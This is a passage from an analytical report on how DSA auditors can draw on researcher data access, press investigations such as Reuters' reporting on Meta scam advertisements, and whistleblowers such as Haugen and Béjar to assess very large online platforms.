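The companies' reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of EU law. The data access regulation takes its definition of a secure processing environment from the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022, which also defines data as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information". That definition would include a manual in a digital file. The Commission did not adopt it in the regulation, but its list of examples includes data on "content moderation systems and processes", so a regulator would have good grounds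 for treating the manual as data.

Meta's point about creating data is more reasonable. A company can object to a request if it does not have the data, and the European Commission explains in a recital that this may be because the data does not exist. Platforms are unlikely to keep a count of fourteen-year-olds whose feeds were mostly about self-harm. But if a platform logs which videos each account received, researchers can ask for the logs and count for themselves.

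### The fine on X and other cases about public data

Platforms cut back access to public data around the time it became a legal right. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. The legal right, in Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, has applied since 2023. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for breaching that article.

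The details are known because a committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision in January 2026, with most figures on applications blacked out. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) found one that the redactors had missed, which shows that X's acceptance rate was 4.7 percent in May 2024. Both have long campaigned for better access, and Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which tried and failed to get data from X. However, the figure comes from the decision itself.

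X had no defined process for assessing applications for data access in the first five months, and later three employees worked on them part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, adds that X approved nobody before 26 January 2024. Accepted applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme. Other researchers could buy the same package for $5,000 a month.

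X also read the law narrowly, rejecting people outside the EU and projects it considered not solely about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission disagreed on both points. A researcher in Canada may collect posts about elections worldwide if the comparison helps explain a risk to European elections. Researchers also don't need an institutional affiliation to get public data, and companies may not charge them for it. The Commission ruled in X's favour on one issue, how long X gave researchers access.

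X is challenging the fine, so the EU courts may yet reject some of these readings. Meanwhile, X has promised to speed up its screening, provide public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). It has six months from July 2026 to make these changes, followed by an external audit. The European Board for Digital Services considered X's action plan insufficient, partly because of the arrangements for that audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

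An auditor could avoid FTI's mistake of relying on X's internal processes by consulting researchers and experts, as the Commission did in exchanges and interviews with more than twenty of them. It could also take a sample of rejected applications and check whether X gave a valid reason for each.

In October 2025, the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, saying that their procedures for requesting public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The Commission's May 2026 list of its data access enforcement included the fine on X and binding commitments from AliExpress, but no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

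Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X, in urgent proceedings, to give the NGO Democracy Reporting International access to public data on the German election. With the vote two weeks away, a quick order was valuable, but it did not settle the law. In an October 2026 update to his summary, Peers wrote that case law had not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court.

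### Collecting data without permission

A platform's terms of service are a contract with its users, and they often forbid automated data collection and fake accounts. A researcher who breaks them risks losing their account or being sued.

In 2021, AlgorithmWatch was running a data donation project on Instagram. Facebook, which owned Instagram, said the project broke data protection law and its terms of service, because the volunteers' browser extension also collected posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch feared a lawsuit it could not afford and ended the project that July.

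Researchers at New York University ran a similar project, the Ad Observatory, which collected political advertisements from volunteers' Facebook feeds. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, cutting off their access to its advertising library. It cited a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Within days, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

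In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an NGO that had reported on hate speech on the platform, and Media Matters, a US group that had found advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. A US judge dismissed the case against the Center in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish it for what it had published, and X appealed. Even a lawsuit that fails can be expensive for a small organisation, and it may deter others from studying the company.

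The X decision gives researchers in the EU some protection. Marsh and Seiling report that the Commission found that a contractual ban on independent access is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". On this reading, eligible researchers don't have to ask before they scrape public data, because waiting for permission could cause the "undue delay" that the law forbids. They can show that they meet the conditions later, if the platform blocks them.

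This protection covers only very large platforms and research on systemic risks in the EU, and it does not release anyone from data protection law. It also may not cover simulated accounts, because a feed built for one invented teenager is not obviously "publicly accessible". The Commission wrote, in a passage Fabbri quotes, that independent access is necessary for research on X's recommender systems. That supports a wider reading, but a researcher using fake accounts would still be taking a legal risk.

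British researchers have fewer rights to platform data than those who study EU platforms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to set up an access scheme, but the government has not yet done so. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that an expert group found significant barriers for researchers on subjects such as children's well-being. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, the group's lead author, Boutopoulou (2026), explains that it proposes first clearer guidance on scraping and then a *safe harbour*, a law that protects researchers from legal action if they follow certain rules. The group also proposes standard procedures for data donation and an independent body that would obtain platforms' internal data and pass them on to researchers.

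The British regulator, Ofcom, is in a much stronger position. It asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures that included how many users had been exposed to harmful content, and the companies lost a High Court challenge to those demands in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). These are the figures outside researchers most often lack, but a regulator's right to see them does not extend to researchers.

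### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Platforms have good reasons to be careful with some of their data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which became public in 2018, an academic used an app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and passed the data to a political consulting firm. Viewing histories can be even more revealing, because they may show that someone is ill, gay or thinking about suicide. Removing the person's name does not always hide who they are.

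The vetting procedure addresses much of this danger. Cambridge Analytica's supplier did not need a regulator's approval and could take the data away. A vetted researcher must have a suitable project and adequate security, and a regulator can require a secure processing environment that records every access. If the platform runs that environment, however, it may be able to see which analyses the researchers carry out before they publish.

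According to Bruns, Weller pointed out that the platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell data to paying customers. This is a fair reply when X refuses someone access to public posts, because X sells those posts. It is a weaker argument for access to viewing histories, which X's $5,000 package does not include.

Trade secrets are a less convincing reason for refusal. A competitor could profit from knowing exactly how TikTok ranks videos, but vetted researchers must be independent from commercial interests and can sign confidentiality agreements. In the Commission's view, commercial considerations may change how a company gives access but do not automatically justify refusing it.

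Security concerns depend more on what researchers publish than on what they see. If a paper gave the exact score at which a spam filter blocks an account, spammers could stay just below it. The researchers could report how often the filter fails and leave out the score.

These safeguards make the results harder to check. Vetted researchers must publish their findings but often cannot share the data behind them, and Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that peer reviewers will be unable to verify the work. They suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of review and publication. One option would be to let a second vetted team repeat the analysis in the same secure environment. Otherwise the public would have to trust a single research team, much as it now has to trust a single auditor.

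The case for wide access to public posts is much stronger than the case against it. Scraping them still creates risks, such as someone compiling a file on one person from thousands of old posts, but Article 40(12) also requires researchers to protect the data. A slow and demanding procedure is justified for private logs, but one that approves nobody in almost eleven months is too restrictive.

### What an auditor can do with unpublished results

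Suppose a university team has obtained the results of a platform's A/B test of its "not interested" button and finds in April that pressing the button reduces similar videos by only 4 percent after a week. The team's paper will appear the following spring, but the auditor must finish its report that August.

The audit regulation lets the auditor use unpublished results, but the research team may not be free to share them. The team received the data solely for research on systemic risks and may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the platform. Telling the auditor the main result is probably easier to justify than handing over users' records, but this depends on the conditions in the reasoned request, and the team would do well to ask the regulator first.

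The auditor can ask the platform for the same test results, so it does not need the team's copy. When a regulator issues a reasoned request, it must publish an overview on the Commission's portal with the research topic, the company and a description of the data. The auditor can read this months before any paper comes out and use it to make its own request. It can then analyse the results itself and base its conclusion on them, even if the researchers tell it nothing. It should also ask whether the platform told the regulator that any of the requested data did not exist, and compare the answer with what it has seen in the company's systems.

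If the team shares its result, the platform will read about it in the audit report, possibly before the paper has been peer reviewed, and can start preparing its reply. Some researchers will prefer to wait, and others may send only their code, which the auditor can run on the platform's data.

Auditors can help researchers in return by naming in their reports the datasets they used, since researchers may otherwise have to guess what a platform records. Companies must also update their data catalogues to reflect their audits.

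## What press investigations add

Journalists have no right to a platform's internal data, but employees sometimes give it to them. In November 2025, Reuters published figures from internal documents at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on how much the company expected to earn from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

### The parts of an investigation

In a press investigation, journalists establish facts that a company has not made public. The resulting article usually combines documents they obtained, tests they ran, interviews, and their own interpretation. An auditor can check some of these much more easily than others, so it makes little sense to accept or reject the article as a whole.

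The Pulitzer Prize-winning Reuters articles by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham contain all four. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces them.

| Part | Example from the Reuters articles | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A projection from late 2024 of revenue from scams and banned goods | Ask Meta for the projection and any later version |
| Tests | Advertisements promising a return of 10 percent a week, which a reporter placed himself | Find those advertisements in Meta's records, or repeat the test |
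| Interviews | A Canadian air force recruiter who said Meta left her hacked account online for weeks after she had reported it | Look up the reports about the account, if the auditor knows whose it was |
| Interpretation | That Meta was reluctant to adopt fixes that could cost it revenue | Read Meta's records of the decisions and ask the people who made them |

Reporters rarely hand over leaked documents. A file may contain a name, a print date or a phrase sent to only a few employees that the company could use to trace the leak. The auditor has no power to demand the file, and EU law restricts even public authorities from making journalists reveal their sources. The auditor therefore can't check whether Reuters left out a page that changes the meaning of the rest. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, complained that the documents "present a selective view".

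An auditor has a legal right to Meta's copies of the documents, so it does not need Reuters' copies. Reuters gave the date and type of many of them, such as a presentation from December 2024, so the auditor can ask for them by description. If Meta can't find a document, the auditor can ask the staff who would have written it. The auditor should not pass on to Meta anything a reporter has told it in confidence, since even a small detail could expose the source.

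Source protection is a bigger obstacle with interviews. The recruiter spoke anonymously, so nobody outside Reuters can look up the more than one hundred reports she thinks people made about her account.

Documents from a lawsuit are easier to use because the company knows which ones the other side has and can dispute their meaning in court. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) uses documents from US lawsuits to examine what Meta and TikTok told the EU about risks to minors.

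### What Meta published and what its staff wrote

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over deceptive advertising. Meta's risk assessment that August described investment in automated detection and a team working around the clock, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Meta's auditor, EY, gave no conclusion that year on whether Facebook and Instagram had properly assessed or reduced their systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating.

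In November 2024, Meta (2024) announced that over 90 percent of the audit's conclusions showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". That percentage must exclude the duties on which EY gave no conclusion, since there were fourteen on each service. A reader of the announcement could easily have thought EY had approved Meta's handling of scams.

According to Reuters, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. They also estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

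According to the documents, Meta banned suspicious advertisers only if its software was at least 95 percent certain that they were committing fraud. Likely scammers below that level had to pay more to win an advertising auction. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of users' valid reports about scammers who had messaged them.

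All of this is consistent with what Meta told the EU, because a team can work around the clock and still reject most valid reports. The risk assessment described Meta's efforts, while the leaked documents contained measurements of the results. An auditor could have asked for such measurements without a leak.

Published figures also gave some reason to ask about fraud and scams. In its transparency reports on Facebook, Meta counted 19 orders from national authorities on these subjects between April and September 2024 (Meta, 2024) and 407 between January and June 2025 (Meta, 2025). Orders on all subjects only about tripled between the two periods, so a general increase in the authorities' activity probably doesn't explain all of the rise.

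### How far the Reuters figures go

The $16 billion is a projection of Meta's income from scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods, though people often repeat it as income from scams alone. The $7 billion is closer to what most people would call scam revenue. Both figures are worldwide, while a DSA audit of Facebook or Instagram concerns the EU, so an auditor would have to ask Meta for separate European figures before using either.

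Stone called the 10.1 percent "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, but he declined to give it. He may be right, and an auditor could quickly check by asking Meta for the later estimate and the method behind it. Without that information, the public has only the higher figure and Meta's statement that it is too high.

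Stone also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in eighteen months. That could mean there were fewer scams, or that people had learned that reporting achieves nothing. To tell the difference, an auditor could take random samples of advertisements from the beginning and end of the period and have people check how many were fraudulent.

In December 2025, Horwitz described a test of his own. He made advertisements asking whether people wanted to earn 10 percent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year. He placed them through small agencies that rent out accounts belonging to large Chinese advertising agencies. He told the small agencies that he meant to break Meta's rules, and they charged him $30 or less to set up each account. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and more than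 three dozen wrote to him. He told them that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

Horwitz's test, like the simulated accounts that academics use, showed that something can happen but not how often. He had a rough comparison, though not a proper control group, because Meta often shut down flagged advertisements immediately when he tried to run them without an agency. He published the name he advertised under, so Meta can look up how its software scored those advertisements and why they ran. An auditor could ask for the same records.

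Reuters had weaker evidence for why Meta disbanded a team that fought scams from China. By Meta's own count, the team had cut banned content's share of Chinese advertising revenue from 19 to 9 percent within half a year. Staff then wrote that they had to pause their work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Reuters could not find out what he had said. Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to step up their efforts worldwide. An auditor can check the fall to 9 percent and the later rise to about 16 percent. The motive is much harder to establish, but an auditor doesn't need it to decide whether the measures were effective.

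### When Meta searched like a regulator

Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Meta had tried to limit what outside investigators could find in its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its services. In 2024, Meta staff noticed that Japanese regulators were searching the database to see how well the company dealt with scams. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. They wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later used the method in other markets, including Europe.

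Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He is right that each deletion removes a real scam. But suppose a country has 10,000 scam advertisements, and the usual searches would find 2,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 2,000, the number of scam advertisements falls by 20 percent, but an outsider who repeats the searches will find none.

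An outsider can try unusual keywords, but Meta can add them to its list later. An auditor can do better by drawing a random sample from Meta's internal records of all the advertisements it has shown. The auditor should also ask for the list of keywords.

### From the reporting to the Commission's findings

By the end of 2025 the Commission had sent Meta a formal request for information about scam advertisements. A spokesman told Reuters, "There are doubts about compliance." The timing suggests that the November article may have played a part, but in September the Commission had already asked Apple, Booking.com, Google and Microsoft about financial scams (European Commission, *Commission requests information under Digital Services Act*, 2025).

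The reporting also reached the Commission through a complaint. On 21 May 2026, the consumer organisation BEUC and 29 other groups complained about Meta, TikTok and Google to the Commission and national regulators, according to BEUC's letter, *Consumer Groups file DSA complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* (2026). BEUC's summary of the complaint, *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), cites Reuters but wrongly dates the leak to December instead of November. It also says that about 10 percent of Meta's revenue "comes from" such advertisements, without mentioning that this was a projection or that Meta disputes it. An auditor who took the figure from BEUC would repeat those errors and would still have only one source for it.

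BEUC's own tests produced new evidence. Between December 2025 and March 2026, consumer groups in 13 countries reported 503 advertisements on Meta's services that they considered fraudulent. Meta took down 146 of them, rejected 216 reports and ignored 90. The other 51 advertisements had disappeared before Meta reviewed them. The figures show what happened when experienced people reported suspected scams, but not how common scams are, because the groups chose which advertisements to report.

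Austria's regulator, KommAustria, commissioned a study that found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic advertisements on Facebook and Instagram within three months. MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026) reports that the study concluded these advertisements amount to a systemic risk under the DSA.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four yearly assessments. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta had not properly assessed the likelihood or severity of the risk, or looked closely enough at common tactics such as AI-generated videos of public figures praising an investment.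 The Commission also found, preliminarily, that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk and to give users adequate tools for reporting them. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

At the end of its press release, the Commission lists its evidence as "publicly available external evidence", internal responses, Meta's replies to its requests, and complaints it had received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It names neither Reuters nor BEUC. The public evidence may include the Reuters articles, and some of the complaints may be BEUC's, since Austrian and Czech consumer groups backed its action. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) presents the findings as following from the evidence BEUC shared, but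 does not mention Reuters.

No source therefore connects the reporting directly to the findings. The Commission had opened its case about eighteen months before the first article, and it could have faulted the risk assessments just by reading them. Its press release omits Meta's revenue from scams, the most striking part of the Reuters story. The documented link is that Reuters published the figures, BEUC cited them in a complaint, and the Commission received that complaint.

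### Housing advertisements on Facebook

An older American case, now concluded, began in October 2016, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home and excluded users to whom Facebook had assigned an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". US law forbids housing advertisements that discriminate by race, but Facebook approved this one within fifteen minutes. Facebook replied that its rules banned discrimination and that an "affinity", which it inferred from people's activity, was not the same as race. It then promised a system to catch such advertisements.

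ProPublica repeated the test a year later with dozens of rental housing advertisements, excluding groups such as African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps from seeing them. Facebook approved every advertisement. The second test was arguably more useful than the first because it showed that the promised fix did not work.

Both tests concerned what an advertiser could choose, so neither could show what Facebook's software did when the advertiser excluded nobody. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and other computer scientists studied this in 2019 by buying advertisements with neutral settings and seeing who received them. Facebook does not report the race of an audience, so they used public voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They targeted white voters in some parts of the state and Black voters in others, then worked out the audience's racial mix from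 Facebook's figures on where people had seen the advertisement.

Facebook showed job advertisements for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85 percent women, and job advertisements for taxi companies to an audience that was 75 percent Black. Housing advertisements also reached racially skewed audiences. Facebook's own predictions of who would respond were part of the cause, so a rule that stopped landlords from choosing whom to exclude would not have solved this.

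Civil rights groups had sued Facebook in the meantime, and in 2019 the company agreed to limit the targeting of advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. The US government brought its own case and settled with Meta in June 2022. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing law, and agreed to change how its software delivered housing advertisements.

The remedy set numerical limits that an outsider could check. For each advertisement, Meta had to compare the people who saw it with the people who were eligible to see it. If women made up 50 percent of the eligible audience but 38 percent of those who saw the advertisement, the difference was 12 percentage points. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10 points for sex in 91.7 percent of the advertisements covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81 percent. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, was to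 verify Meta's results, under court oversight that was to last until June 2026.

The reporters needed only a credit card and a 15-minute wait to find the problem, but the federal settlement came nearly six years later. The academics' work was needed to show that the delivery software was at fault as well as the menu of options. Guidehouse had a much easier task than a DSA auditor, who has to judge whether a measure is "effective" without an agreed number to compare it with.

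### Does press coverage sway auditors?

Press coverage may influence auditors even when it tells them nothing new. Researchers have studied this mostly in financial audits, where auditors must warn investors if they seriously doubt that a company can survive the coming year. In a 1997 study of companies that went bankrupt, Jane Mutchler, William Hopwood and James McKeown found that auditors had more often given this warning beforehand when the press had carried very bad news about the company. But troubled companies attract both bad press and warnings, so this does not show that the articles influenced the auditors.

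In an experiment published in 2003 as *Why Press Coverage of a Client Influences the Audit Opinion*, the accounting researcher Jennifer Joe asked practising auditors to judge a company in financial trouble. Some of them also saw press coverage of bad news that was already in the file. These auditors thought bankruptcy more likely and were more inclined to warn in their audit opinion that the company might fail, although they had no new facts about its finances.

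This may be partly rational. Lenders and customers read the same press and may abandon the company, so an article about a possible bankruptcy can make one more likely. An article about scam advertisements does not produce more scams, so a DSA auditor would have less excuse for reacting the same way.

A later study, published in 2019 by Jenna Burke, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash, examined coverage of subjects closer to those in the DSA. It looked at negative reports about US companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Companies with such coverage paid higher audit fees, and their auditors were more likely to resign. The higher fees could reflect extra work or a premium for the risk to the auditor's reputation, and only extra work would improve the audit. The study was observational, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result.

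All these studies concern financial auditors, and it is uncertain how well they apply to audits of online platforms. If the effect does carry over, the stage at which an auditor reacts matters. Testing a recommender system because of an article takes some extra time at worst, and the audit regulation may require it. But giving a negative conclusion because of heavy news coverage would be a mistake if the tests found no problems. An auditor can guard against this by writing down what its own evidence supports before it reads the coverage, and then listing which facts in the coverage are new.

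### What reporters leave out

Reporters need a story that they can document and that readers will care about, such as a secret memo about $16 billion. A complaint form that loses every fifth report from Estonian users may break the law just as clearly, but reporters probably couldn't document it or interest readers in it.

The supply of documents also affects which companies look bad. The Reuters documents came from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff, much as the Facebook Files of 2021 came from a former employee. Nobody has leaked a comparable set on scams from TikTok, but BEUC's tests give little reason to think that TikTok did better. Meta removed 32 percent of the advertisements the consumer groups reported and TikTok removed 35 percent, excluding those that had disappeared before review. For an auditor, the lack of headlines about TikTok is weak evidence of good conduct,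 because such headlines depend on employees leaking documents.

Large news organisations publish mainly in languages with many readers, and a newsroom in Malta or Latvia may not have a reporter who can spend months on one platform. Limited coverage in a country is therefore weak evidence that platforms cause few problems there.

Attention in one country may increase scams in another. According to Reuters, Meta's managers decided in late 2024 to concentrate on scams in countries where they feared regulators would act soon. When Taiwan forced Meta to verify all its advertisers, scam advertisements fell there, but Meta's experiments showed that its software displayed the blocked ones more often elsewhere, and staff noted that the harm would move too. If the same thing happens within the EU, scams will shift towards the countries that reporters and regulators watch least. An auditor could check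 this by taking samples of equal size from Meta's records in every member state, including those where the press has never covered the problem.

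## What whistleblowers add

The Reuters articles on scam advertising relied on documents from inside Meta. People who have seen such documents can also go to a regulator or a parliament, and they can explain what the documents mean. Few of them come forward, and each has seen only part of the company. But they can often reveal what the company knew, which simulated accounts and test purchases cannot.

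### Who counts as a whistleblower

A *whistleblower* is a current or former worker who discloses information they learned through their job about suspected wrongdoing. Suppose a video platform tests a night-time limit for teenagers, finds that they sleep more, and drops the idea because they also watch less. An engineer who reports this to the Commission is a whistleblower.

If an employee posts internal test results online under a false name, she is an anonymous leaker. Her motive may be the same as a whistleblower's, but an auditor can't ask her what the results leave out or be sure that she worked at the company. A mother who reports that her son watches videos until three in the morning is a user with a complaint. She knows what happened to her son, but not that the company once tested a limit on viewing time.

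The auditor uses its right to question staff to interview the engineer's colleague, who also knows about the test. But the company probably arranged the meeting, and he may not mention the test unless someone asks.

### What insiders can show

When an outside study shows that a risk exists, an internal memo can show that somebody at the company knew about it. If the company's risk assessment then leaves the risk out, the auditor has found an omission and doesn't need to argue about whether the company could have noticed it.

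Whistleblowers can also reveal tests that the company ran and shelved, which an auditor might not know to ask for. They may not need to hand over any documents, because the name and month of a test are enough for the auditor to make a precise request.

Fixes that the platform rejected matter most when an auditor judges its measures under Article 35. If a campaign group proposes a night-time limit, the platform can reply that the limit would not work. That reply is much less convincing if the platform's own engineers built the limit and found that it worked.

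Large platforms run thousands of tests and drop many of them for ordinary reasons that a whistleblower may not know. For example, a researcher may have read a memo recommending a fix but missed the meeting where someone explained that the fix would mean collecting every teenager's identity card. A slide made by one team is not proof that the chief executive saw it. A whistleblower who has just lost their job may also be angry with the company, so an auditor should check the claims against the company's records.

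### Frances Haugen and the Facebook Files

Frances Haugen was a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation among other things. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing "The Facebook Files", a series of articles based on them. Haugen also filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, and testified before the US Senate in October.

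Some of the documents concerned *cross-check*, a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users an extra review before Facebook removed them. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, a body it set up to rule on disputed moderation decisions, that cross-check affected only a "small number of decisions". The Journal reported that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Employees who reviewed it in 2019 had written, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Facebook replied that much of this information was outdated and that cross-check existed to prevent mistakes.

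Months before the leak, the Oversight Board asked Facebook about cross-check and received a misleading answer. In October 2021, the Board concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and Facebook admitted that it should not have said that cross-check applied to a small number of decisions. After a longer review, the Board found in December 2022 that the company had designed the programme mainly around its business interests. An auditor who relies on interviews and written replies could easily be misled as the Board was.

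The best-known documents, on teenagers' mental health, are harder to interpret. Facebook's researchers wrote on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that on the survey's other eleven subjects, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Facebook then published two of the presentations with its own comments, confirming that they were genuine.

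Facebook's correction matters. If half of all teenage girls felt bad about their bodies, a third of that half would be about 17 percent of all girls. The girls may also have been wrong about the cause. Even so, the company had asked them and received a worrying answer, so an auditor would want to know what it did next.

The documents also show that Facebook limited a fix its staff had proposed. In 2018, Facebook changed its recommender system to favour posts that people would comment on and share. European political parties later told its researchers that this pushed them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. A manager wrote in 2020 that Mark Zuckerberg would not extend this fix widely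 if it materially reduced the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, but nobody at the company seems to have claimed that it was.

Facebook pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had repeatedly told senators that she did not work on the subjects they asked about. That is a fair reason to discount her opinions on child safety, but it does not affect what other employees wrote in the documents.

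### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

Haugen's disclosures may have made it harder for later whistleblowers to find such documents. In September 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on material about virtual reality that current and former Meta employees had given to the US Congress. The Post wrote that about six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects. The company suggested that researchers involve its lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, and write more vaguely, avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

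The most serious claim concerned an interview in Germany. Jason Sattizahn, then a researcher at Meta, said a teenage boy had told the research team that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his boss then ordered the team to delete the recording and written notes of the boy's account. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee the day after the article appeared.

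Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022 on social issues, including young people's safety. About the recording, it said that privacy law requires companies to delete information they collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

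Meta's legal argument offers a reason for deleting the recording, so it does not contradict Sattizahn's account. But a company can delete a child's personal details and still note that an interviewee described adults propositioning a child. The number of approved studies does not settle the matter either, because a company can approve 180 studies and still discourage staff from writing down what they find. The hearing did not establish who ordered what. The claim about the deletion therefore rests mainly on testimony, while documents support the claim about the lawyers' advice.

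Meta's virtual reality services are not on the Commission's list of very large platforms, so no DSA auditor has to examine them. The advice on wording could still affect an audit of Facebook or Instagram. An auditor who searches the files for "not compliant" will find little if researchers have learned to avoid the phrase. The auditor would do better to ask for the guidance the company's lawyers give researchers, and to compare a few early drafts with the final reports. In EU competition investigations, a company can't claim legal privilege for advice from its in-house lawyers, but it is unclear whether a DSA auditor could insist on seeing such advice.

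### Béjar's tests of Instagram's safety tools

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and worked as a consultant for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In November 2023, he told the US Senate about an internal survey in which 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the previous week. He also said that the company's safety tools did little to help. Outsiders could check that claim by testing the tools, although they could not repeat the survey.

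Béjar did so in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published in September 2025 with several child safety organisations and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at two US universities. They listed 53 safety tools that Instagram had announced for teenagers and tested 47 of them with accounts posing as teenagers and adults. They then compared each result with what Meta had promised.

| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share |
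|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Discontinued, or easy to get around, often in under three minutes | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow | Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Green | Worked as promised | 8 | 17% |

In one test, an abusive message telling the recipient to kill herself got past the safeguards meant to catch it. Reuters repeated some of the tests, and its reporters got around blocked searches by slightly changing the search terms.

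Meta said the study misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools worked. It added that teenagers in its protected accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. That could be true even if most of the tools are easy to get around, because many teenagers will never try. The study can't show how much harm the tools prevent. It also gives each tool equal weight, although a limit on messages from adults probably matters more than a reminder to take a break. And it counts a discontinued tool as a failure even if Meta moved its function to another tool.

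Still, anyone who doubts a rating can open two accounts and try the tool, so the result doesn't depend on whether Béjar's memory is accurate or he resents his former employer. His inside knowledge helped him decide what to test, and whistleblowers can help auditors do the same. At ten minutes each, Instagram's auditor could retest all 47 tools in about eight hours, not counting account setup.

### How often employees uncover fraud

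Nobody has counted who first uncovers breaches of the DSA. The closest figures concern fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated, and its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories.

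| Who uncovered the fraud | Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Fraud examiners, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | about 22% (52% of tips) |
| All tips, including from customers and suppliers | no comparable figure | 43% |
| Press | 13% | not listed separately |
| External auditors | 10% | 3% |

In both samples, employees uncovered more frauds than external auditors did. But the fraud examiners mostly describe employees who steal from their employer. The company is the victim and wants these reports, so it sets up a hotline and rewards callers, or at least doesn't punish them. A platform that profits from a recommender system has the opposite incentive when an employee reports that the system harms children.

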